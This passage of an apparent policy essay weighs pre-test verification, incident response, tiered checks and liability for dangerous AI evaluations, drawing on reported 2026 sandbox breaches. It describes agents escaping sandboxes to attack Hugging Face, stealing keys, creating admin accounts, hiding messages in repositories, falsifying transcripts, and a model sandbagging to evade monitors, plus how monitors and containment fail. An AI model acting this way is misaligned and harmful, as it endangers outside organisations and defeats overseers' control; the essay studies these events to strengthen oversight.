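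Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports Amodei's suggestion that auditors stage simulated cyberattacks to find out how well a laboratory protects its models from theft. Auditors could easily use the same method before a test to check how well a sandbox contains an agent. Deutscher also reports that OpenAI's leaders, writing a few hours later, wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past successive capability thresholds. They too ask for proof in advance, but as a condition for building more capable models rather than for running a test.

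### Raftari's proof before, during and after a run

Raftari's framework applies to the test itself. It divides the work into five stages: testers anticipate the risks, constrain the agent, verify the boundary, observe and intervene, and learn from what happened. Testers must produce evidence at each stage to be authorised to start the next.

Before a run, the organisation completes a risk case that lists the model, the type of task, the disabled safeguards, the limit on computing power, the services the agent can reach, the outsiders who might be harmed, and who can stop the test. Testers check that the task has a solution and that fictional targets do not share names with real organisations. They also try the network routes and logins, and assign a separate agent to look for unintended ways out.

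During the run, a control system that the agent cannot change compares each proposed action with a signed list of what the agent may do. The action goes ahead only if its type and the system it affects are permitted, its estimated risk is below a set threshold, and its authorisation is still valid. Testers also choose two warning levels in advance. Reaching the lower one pauses the run for independent review, and reaching the higher one ends it and all related runs.

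After an incident, testing resumes only when the repair addresses the cause and a supervised attack has failed to breach the new boundary. Based on the published record, OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have met this condition.

Raftari suggests scoring six parts of the boundary (scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response) from 0 to 1. The overall score is either the lowest of the six or their product, so if every part scores 0.95, it is either 0.95 or about 0.74. Multiplying assumes that the parts fail independently and that the boundary fails if any part does. This is a severe test, since Raftari also wants the layers to back each other up. Two independent barriers that each fail 5 per cent of the time will both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. But they protect much less if they depend on the same login or service, as many of OpenAI's sandboxes did. Raftari has not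 calibrated these scores against real tests.

The framework also stops short of the strict position because it does not require an outside body to approve every test before it starts. Named staff at the developer and the organisation running the evaluation sign the risk case, and Raftari wants them to test the boundary independently.

Raftari has not yet tested the framework, but proposes an experiment that could count against it. Researchers would start with ordinary controls in a simulated company network that has no route to the public internet, then add the new layers one at a time and together. In some trials, they would seal the network but plant weaknesses in it. In others, they would tell the agent it was offline while a decoy network was reachable.

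Raftari says it would count against the framework's added complexity if ordinary controls performed equally well at lower cost. Testers should revise or reject an individual layer if agents routinely get around the list of permitted actions, if letting an agent give up spoils the measurement of its abilities, or if monitors raise more false alarms than people can handle. They should revise or reject the whole framework if it does not reduce unauthorised actions and the time to containment while keeping the evaluation useful.

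The effect of letting an agent give up will be especially important, because an agent that stops early may miss a solution it would have found later. Raftari predicts that stopping after repeated failure will reduce boundary probing on unsolved tasks without much loss of performance on solvable ones. If that is wrong, testers will have to accept less information than they wanted to keep the test safe.

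### False confidence

A passed check could make people less careful. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the research group AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports requiring risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game.

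These criticisms are aimed at Amodei's plan and at judgements about models. Some questions in a sandbox check are easier, such as whether a network connection is open, which a reviewer can settle by trying it. Anthropic and Irregular were also overconfident without a required approval, as both believed the connection was closed.

The danger remains where the reviewer has to rely on judgement. Raftari describes how approval becomes nominal when a person routinely confirms recommendations without examining them, and suggests slipping prohibited proposals into the queue to measure how often reviewers reject them. This would soon expose a reviewer who approved everything. Approval should also expire and cover only the set-up that the reviewer examined, and monitoring should continue in case the review missed something. None of this guarantees that staff will stay alert once they have a signed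 approval, and no one has run the experiments needed to find out.

### Failures that nobody has listed

The agents that reached Hugging Face escaped through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about, so it could not have been on a checklist. More capable models will probably find other unknown flaws, and a reviewer who checks only for known problems may approve a sandbox that the next model can escape.

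Lists are still useful because most known test breaches involved ordinary faults, such as the open connection at Irregular. For unknown faults, advocates of a gate need different evidence. Raftari would have testers assume that the agent can find weaknesses and then show that its harmful effects stay limited anyway. A second barrier outside the agent's reach can stop an unauthorised connection even if nobody knows how the agent got past the first. The reviewer can then ask what the agent could reach after a failure, without foreseeing every cause.

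This reply has limits, because a second barrier may have an unknown flaw of its own. A separate agent that searches for ways out may be less capable than the new model being tested. Testers who deliberately give an agent open internet access, as AISI did, also leave much more within its reach. Advocates of required verification therefore cannot promise certainty. No high-risk test could start if they demanded it, so they have to say how much evidence is enough.

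## The case for relying on detection, response and learning

If no check can rule out unknown flaws, a laboratory needs a way to deal with those that get through. It could make detection, response and learning its main safeguard.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies handle the risks of new technology. He contrasted anticipation with resilience, and Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his definitions. Anticipation means trying to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear, and to recover from them. For example, banning a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry's ability to quickly supply a treatment for a new disease is a form of resilience.

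Wildavsky thought that modern societies put too much effort into anticipating dangers. People can imagine far more dangers than ever occur, and guarding against the wrong ones uses up resources they will need for the real ones. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) added that proving no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. He believed that safety improves as people correct their mistakes, so a society that allows fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected.

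Anticipation also requires more knowledge than resilience. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, people must know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is and whether an effective remedy exists. Resilience depends on resources that help with almost any problem, such as organisation, knowledge, money and communication.

Wildavsky allowed exceptions. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay that covers the book, explains that he preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of these, he still favoured resilience, because the preventive measure may do more harm than good. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) also gives severity as a reason to anticipate, saying that where the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties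 from which they could not recover. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky said he would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leave the rest to response, since relying on resilience for everything would overload it.

By these standards, somebody should have checked the open internet connection at Irregular, because the danger was familiar and the fix would have taken little effort. The escape at OpenAI was much harder to predict. OpenAI attributes it to unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software and indirect network paths, and a reviewer would have had to foresee how these would work together. It was also the most extensive intrusion among the known test breaches, which supports the view that the most important failures are the ones nobody listed beforehand. But it is only one case, and most of the other breaches came from ordinary faults.

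A test of a new model can be both unfamiliar and very dangerous, and this theory can give conflicting advice about such tests. In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) recommended prevention for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and thought a general capacity to respond might be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. Wildavsky and Weiner's exception favors prevention if the harm would be irreversible. The case for response is therefore strongest when victims could recover from a test's worst plausible outcome.

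### What errors teach

Testers often learn what to check only after something has gone wrong. An internal OpenAI model that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture misbehaved during limited, monitored use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that it paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. A reviewer could not have required those evaluations beforehand because nobody had thought of them.

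The Hugging Face breach similarly led OpenAI to build an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Testers could try keeping some of those instructions in a hacking test, but they would have to check whether this also lowers the model's score. Other users of the package store also benefited from the breach, because OpenAI reported the flaws to the manufacturer, JFrog, and helped check the repairs.

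Even a good check loses value over time. Wildavsky wrote that safety has a half-life and declines unless people keep renewing it. After its breach, OpenAI similarly concluded that computing environments change quickly and that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap. A check made on the first day of a long evaluation cannot detect a gap that opens on the tenth, but a monitor might.

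Delaying hazardous tests can also be dangerous, because developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. If a poorly designed approval process holds up only the test while engineers continue to use the model, the company is exposed to a danger it has not measured. This argument is weaker if the developer also suspends training and internal use, because the undiscovered danger then has less opportunity to cause harm.

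Short's main objection is that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but paid little attention to how fairly they were distributed. People harmed by somebody else's error may not be reassured that society learned from it. In July, OpenAI gained much of the knowledge from the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, while Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion itself.

### Defences outside the laboratory

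Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected component of the defences against AI risks and say it must become central (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, is only one part. They write about how society withstands advanced AI and do not discuss sandbox checks, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want a reviewer to approve every high-risk test.

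Kapoor and Narayanan use computer worms to explain the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When worms began to spread over the internet, defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. These defences work wherever an attack comes from, so they also protect against an agent that has left its test environment. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the July intrusion before OpenAI knew of it.

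But many organisations are less well protected, and Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They think governments have neglected resilience partly because it requires many bodies to work together, whereas restricting AI companies needs only one decision. They also object that restricting what companies release puts the burden on toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools. That objection is weak when applied to controls on testing, because the laboratory itself creates the danger by running the experiment.

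### How a response works

A response starts with detection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI's new two-stage monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators then examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to bypass safeguards.

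Someone then needs the authority to stop the run. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts, including those for violations of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people who respond may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an engineer no longer has to prove that a breach is under way to justify stopping. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

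OpenAI's timeline for 19 July lists the theft of stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm. Under these limits, a team that took the full 30 minutes to send the notice and another 30 to decide would have paused the evaluation more than an hour and a half before the theft. The same limits might have been too long for the Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic, in which the malicious package was public for only about an hour.

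Containment includes removing what the agents have left behind, which stopping the run does not do. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders went much further than they had in the 5 July repair. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. They also cut the sandboxes' outbound connections.

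Victims need to hear about a breach quickly so they can change passwords and search their own records. Telling them can also help the laboratory. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen logins, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that an OpenAI address had appeared in its own investigation. Both companies could then see that they were probably investigating the same event.

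The investigation should establish whether the testers overlooked the danger or foresaw it and relied on a protection that failed. They need a new check if they overlooked the danger, or a stronger barrier if the protection failed. Other laboratories then need to hear the result. Anthropic, for example, searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

### A national incident regime

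A government could require some of these steps. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system for the United States modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a national security case, a safety case limited to threats to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident.

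The definition includes near misses. Ortega compares it with American nuclear rules, under which one plant reported in 2024 that a secondary containment facility had been out of order for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Under the definition, staff in the middle of an emergency only have to judge whether something they had claimed now looks less true, not whether the event could plausibly lead to disaster.

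The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model. It could then order all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to make the necessary changes.

Ortega's proposal covers publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the test breaches of 2026, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that agents in its sandboxes could not reach the internet without permission, the events of 26 May would have contradicted that claim. An internal team noticed the forbidden access at about that time, so a report would have been due more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging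 Face.

The proposal has gaps. Developers could reduce the number of reportable incidents by claiming as little as possible, and Ortega suggests that the agency might review the cases before release to prevent this. The 24 hours begin only when the laboratory discovers a breach, so a breach that goes unnoticed for months also goes unreported for months. The definition works only if the developer has made its safety claims beforehand, so a system for responding to incidents depends on some of the preparatory work that supporters of verification want.

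### Whether anyone notices and stops the run

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, so the security team could have stopped the evaluation before agents entered Hugging Face. But the agents had reached the internet on 8 July and broke into another outside customer's application on 9 July, two days before they entered Hugging Face. An alert only a day ahead would have been too late for that customer. OpenAI had also studied the event closely before making the estimate. The company says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour, and its monitors may do less well with a kind it has not seen.

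An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why, but one possible reason is that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the early signs of a breach can look like the assigned work. Under the new rule, the responders could not have dismissed the alert as false, because the activity was real. They would have had to pause the run only if the system had classed the alert as severe.

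False alarms will make this rule harder to follow. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six involved breaches. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 100 would have produced about 1,410 false alarms in a programme of that size, or 235 for each run that involved a breach. Staff who had paused hundreds of harmless runs would probably start to clear alerts too readily, and managers might raise the alert threshold.

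Since the breach, OpenAI has shown that it will stop expensive work. In August, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. But senior leaders made these decisions after a public breach, with time to consider them. By contrast, an engineer who receives an ambiguous alert at night has to interrupt a colleague's experiment before anyone knows whether there is a problem.

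Before a dangerous run, a laboratory can test its staff's response by sending an unannounced false alert during a harmless evaluation and timing how long they take to pause the evaluation. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its technical controls work. A false-alert drill would also test the people who have to use those controls.

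## The case for matching the check to the risk, and the checks now made before a run

Approving every test in advance would use up most of a reviewer's time on tests that could hardly hurt anyone, while relying on response alone would leave outsiders exposed to the few dangerous ones. The middle position is to give ordinary tests a light check, require dangerous tests to pass a strict one before they start, and monitor both with a response prepared in case of a breach.

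Four features make a test dangerous, mainly in combination: a capable model, powerful tools, reduced safeguards and connections to outside systems. A very capable model that can only write text can do harm only if a person acts on what it writes, and a weak model will mostly produce failed commands even with a command line and an open network. When a test combines all four features, as AISI's July tests did, the model can attack somebody else's computers, has a route to them, and has no filter blocking it. Anthropic and Irregular believed their tests combined only three of the features because they thought the network was closed. A team can therefore put a test in the wrong tier by being wrong about one setting.

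Sorting tests by risk saves money and attention. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and the strictest tier also needs engineers and on-call staff.

In practice, laboratories use simpler rules than a combination of four features. OpenAI applies its strictest security requirements to all cyber work and to all work with its Astra models. Anthropic's rules for outside testers apply to cyber evaluations of models with reduced safeguards, but not to customers who use the protected public versions. AISI leaves more to judgement, with sandboxing guidance that supports case-by-case decisions by a senior official responsible for the evaluation and a technical lead. It also offers a separate tool with stronger isolation for high-risk evaluations.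 Simple rules cover some harmless work, but they are harder to justify ignoring. AISI's judgement about internet access was reasonable for weaker models, but AISI did not revise it for stronger ones.

### What Anthropic asks of its testing partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents. It had concluded that it was relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The evaluations had resumed by the end of August under new rules. Anthropic follows these rules internally and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow them too.

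The rules start with a sandbox that has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the interface through which the model runs. The access keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, where an agent can't copy them. Testers have to verify this configuration before every evaluation, a check that would have caught the open connection at Irregular. It would not catch a connection that somebody opens after the evaluation begins, or an unknown flaw in the sandbox.

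Partners look for unknown flaws by first having the model under test attack its own sandbox. The model studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet is off, and ideally the test takes place inside a second sandbox. Using the model itself, rather than the separate agent Raftari proposes, removes any mismatch in ability between the attacker and the model being evaluated. It also makes the check itself a dangerous experiment, which is why the second sandbox matters. Anthropic wants partners to test at length because an evaluation may have thousands of runs, and a model that escapes once in 300 attempts has only about a 3 per cent chance of escaping in the first ten.

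Partners also have to confirm that each task can be solved, at least in principle, because stuck agents tend to look for other ways to finish. AISI is adding a slightly stricter check, that agents can solve the task by the intended route, which would also catch tasks where that route is broken but another solution exists. Neither check covers a task that becomes impossible during the run, as happened when Anthropic's January agent disabled its own target. Testers could address that by ending a run automatically when the target stops responding.

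Every prompt must then set out the scope of the exercise: the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants the limits written as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, an order still applies, but a description becomes false, which Anthropic thinks may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. Written scope also fills the gap at AISI, where agents had open internet access and no rules for using it. But it works only as far as the model obeys, and AISI now holds that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

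A live monitor is meant to catch what the other checks miss. It compares the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the written scope, and if the agent goes outside that scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier for its internal tests that blocks suspicious actions before they run. The partner rules don't require such blocking, so a partner's monitor might end the run only after the first forbidden action, which is too late if that action publishes a malicious package.

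None of these rules requires anyone outside the testing organisation to confirm the results. Anthropic's experience with its training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which its models learn, suggests that outside confirmation could matter. In April it froze changes to those environments for about a month and required every repaired one to be certified again before returning to training. The review flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, for problems that included broken tasks and misconfigurations. But in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

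### Who gets a network connection

Some evaluations need internet access, and the three organisations handle these differently. Anthropic will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. AISI now requires teams to justify internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. It is also building finer controls into its simulated networks, so that an agent could, for example, reach a software library but not a messaging service.

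AISI already had such controls in all its other evaluations. Until July, its hacking tests, where an agent could do the most damage, had the loosest networks because realism seemed to require openness. A rule that asks only for a justification might not have changed this, since AISI could say that the agents needed to download tools. A reviewer would do better to ask whether a narrower connection would have served the same purpose.

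OpenAI has gone further by barring high-risk workloads (jobs such as evaluations or training runs) from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service. When specific high-risk work requires web content, it may use a store of saved pages. Other research gets access to that store only case by case. OpenAI enforces the limits on high-risk work with two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. The outer layer should stop an agent even after it has taken over a shared service such as the package store.

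This did not prevent another failure on 20 September, when a configuration error let a research model in training get past the network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed the failure in November. Redundant layers can make such errors harder to notice, because while one layer blocks every connection, nobody sees that the other is open. Testers therefore need to try each layer separately. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, a more cautious response than its quick restart in July.

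OpenAI also changed how it resumes work after a stop. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then judged each workload individually. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority for the new, more secure environments, which partly addresses the concern that strict checks delay the tests that reveal danger while other work continues.

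By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models with no live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. It relies more on alignment and other controls later, as the model gets wider access, and requires a safety review for each move to a new stage. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models also continually attack the research environment to test its containment.

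### What OpenAI required for Astra

Before any of the breaches, OpenAI had a policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, that ties safeguards to a model's level of risk. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

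In early August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause for any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the requirements included encryption and tighter access controls to protect saved copies of the model from theft. The other requirements concern what the model itself might do. Monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools, and alerts go to people who can stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

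One alignment test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and added surrounding security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked these systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement on the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI cautions in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and it kept the monitoring in place.

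The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August under the new requirements, then confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September after more tests. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, a goal to work towards.

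In November OpenAI described software that enforces part of this. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, and when it requests output from a model, a central system called Control Room checks whether the job still has permission. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if Control Room fails, every request is denied. Requiring a safety case for every job fits the middle position as long as a harmless job needs only a short one and a dangerous job needs much more.

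### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose that the team from the earlier example, which wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network, has prepared 54 tasks, plans 20 attempts at each and will let the agent work for up to eight hours per attempt. (The figures are invented, but the checks follow the rules above.)

The team first assigns the evaluation a tier. It treats the model as highly capable because the model is new. The test requires a command line and disabled filters, so the outside connection is the only dangerous feature the team can remove. The team had wanted internet access so that agents could download tools, but it can copy the usual tools into the sandbox beforehand and close the network. The evaluation still belongs in the strict tier, because three of the four dangerous features remain and the fourth would be present if the network were mistakenly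 left open.

| Check | What the team does | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | Tries to load a public web page from the test machine. Then opens the inner layer, with no agent running, and confirms that the outer layer still blocks the connection | Before each evaluation, and after any change to the network or a shared service |
| Attack by the model | Has the model try to leave the sandbox 100 times, for up to eight hours each, under supervision and inside a second sandbox without internet | New model version, longer time allowance, new tools or a repaired sandbox |
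| Solvable tasks | Carries out the intended solution to each task and compares fictional company names with real ones. Four tasks fail, which leaves 50 tasks and 1,000 runs | New or edited tasks, or changes to the simulated network |
| Written scope | Has a second person read the prompt for its targets, permitted actions and network limits | New prompt or new targets |
| Monitor and stop | Stages a harmless forbidden action, once during the day and once at night, and times the alert and the stop | Changes to the monitor, the model or the on-call arrangements |

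Failing any check postpones the start. If the model escapes its sandbox on the sixtieth attempt, the team repairs the flaw and restarts the 100 attempts, because the earlier ones tested a different sandbox. Even 100 attempts without an escape are fairly weak evidence about 1,000 runs. Someone inside or outside the company with the authority to refuse the run then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

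If the answer is yes, the team starts with ten runs and reads every transcript before going on to 100 more, and then to the remaining 890. Any action outside the written scope pauses all runs, since the other agents use the same model and sandbox. Given OpenAI's estimate of the monitoring overhead, the 1,000 monitored runs would use about as much computing power as 1,200 unmonitored ones.

Halfway through, the team may want to raise the time limit from eight hours to 24 because several agents ran out of time close to a solution. This change affects safety because OpenAI found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. A clean eight-hour test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in the twentieth hour, so the team has to repeat the model's attack on the sandbox with the longer limit, but doesn't need to solve the tasks again. If the team switches to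 a new version of the model, it has to repeat the attack, test the monitor again and return to the first ten runs. An unexplained alert should also stop the evaluation until someone has explained it, even if the set-up hasn't changed, because it casts doubt on evidence the team has already accepted.

The same model answering 1,000 chemistry questions without tools would need hardly any of this. Someone would confirm that the tools were off and keep the records.

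### Choosing a tier before the results are in

One objection to tiers is that they depend on the model's capability, which the test is meant to measure. If the team's estimates are too low, the models that most exceed them get the weakest containment.

The objection has limited force for hacking tests, because the task, the tools and the missing filters are known in advance. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they put the evaluation in the strict tier whatever the model can do. The estimate matters much more for work that nobody thinks of as dangerous. OpenAI's first warnings in May came from agents trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a missing file. A laboratory that assigned tiers by task alone would have treated those training runs as ordinary. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rule for Astra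 covers any use with tools. Capable models therefore get stricter treatment even for routine tasks.

A laboratory can also decide in advance what to do when it is unsure. OpenAI moved Astra to the stricter tier because it could not rule out Critical capability, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. But the evaluations that first raised the suspicion took place before the stricter controls for Astra were in force. A laboratory can avoid this by starting every markedly stronger model in the strictest tier and relaxing the controls as results come in, though this delays some work that proves harmless.

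Relaxing the controls means trusting a low score, and a model might score low on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra would do so unprompted. A model could also hold back when asked to attack its own sandbox, which would make a weak sandbox look strong. A low score alone is therefore a poor reason to move a model to a lighter tier. Removing its tools or network access is a better reason, because an engineer can confirm either change without relying on the model's cooperation.

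## Whether the harm from a breach can be limited or paid for afterwards

How strict a check should be before an experiment depends partly on whether the laboratory could repair the damage from a breach or pay for it in full. If it could, outsiders would end up no worse off, and the expectation of having to pay would give the laboratory a reason to take care. Otherwise, the main protection would have to come before the experiment. Economists have long studied this choice between prevention and compensation for other hazards, such as new drugs and toxic waste.

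### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, people decide for themselves how careful to be but must pay those they injure. Under safety regulation, an authority sets requirements in advance and enforces them whether or not an accident happens. Shavell identified four considerations that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies had mostly chosen sensibly, using liability for typical injuries and adding regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment.

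The case for liability is stronger when the party creating the risk understands it better than the authority does, because a party that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. An AI laboratory knows its model, its sandbox and its past alarms far better than a government agency could. But that advantage is smaller when the model's abilities are still unknown, and it doesn't apply to simple faults such as the open connection at Irregular. This supports leaving the design of a sandbox to the laboratory, while requiring checks for familiar faults that anyone can test for.

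The ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company with $10 million runs a test that could do $1 billion of damage, its financial reason to take care is the same as if the damage could never exceed $10 million. Large developers could probably have paid for the known damage from 2026, but a small testing company might not survive one serious claim. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider's terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A similar clause in a contract between a developer and a testing company could shift liability to whichever is less able to pay.

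Governments sometimes deal with this by requiring minimum assets or insurance, and Shavell (2005) cites such rules for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Compulsory insurance makes a laboratory more careful only if the insurer can see its precautions and charges less for better ones. An insurer that inspected sandboxes before setting a premium would do some of the work of an independent reviewer.

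A laboratory that causes a breach during a test has a good chance of escaping suit. If victims sued successfully after only one breach in four, the laboratory would expect to pay for a quarter of the harm it caused, unless courts quadrupled the damages. Victims cannot sue over a breach they never hear about, and most of the victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing. Hugging Face did notice, but it believed for five days that it was under criminal attack, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested that allegation, and not every incident was a successful attack.

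Better records would help, and *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls an agent's logging should keep tamper-evident records of its prompts, tool use, approvals and permissions. Ordinary transcripts may not be enough, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs.

For most tests, liability costs less to run than inspection, because courts need to act only after harm, whereas inspectors also spend time on harmless tests. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this makes the negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it was careless, cheaper to enforce than regulation. Liability loses this advantage when the check is as quick as trying to load a web page, since a lawsuit over a breach that the check could have prevented might take years.

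### Using rules and liability together

Governments often use both systems. A drug maker, for instance, has to test a new drug before selling it and can still face lawsuits afterwards. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, explained that this can make sense under a negligence rule because a company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will consider sufficient.

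In the 1987 working paper by Kolstad and colleagues, the company chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of its precautions plus its expected liability, which is the expected cost of accidents multiplied by the chance that a court will find it careless. More care reduces both accidents and the chance of losing in court. If the legal standard is only slightly uncertain, a little extra care greatly improves the company's chance of winning, so it tends to take more care than is best for society.

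If the standard is very uncertain, extra care hardly changes the outcome in court. A company that sees a 40 per cent chance of losing expects to save only 40 cents in damages for each dollar of harm it prevents, so it will take too little care. The working paper gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of such uncertainty.

A compulsory minimum level of care can correct this. Kolstad and colleagues found that the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to take more care than the minimum requires. The two should be equal only if no lawsuit could succeed, which they thought might be the case for harms so new that their consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic. If companies are already too careful, a minimum makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title,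 completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

For AI tests, the model supports a short list of compulsory checks, with liability for whatever the list leaves out. It supports stricter verification beforehand only for tests whose worst outcomes no lawsuit could deal with.

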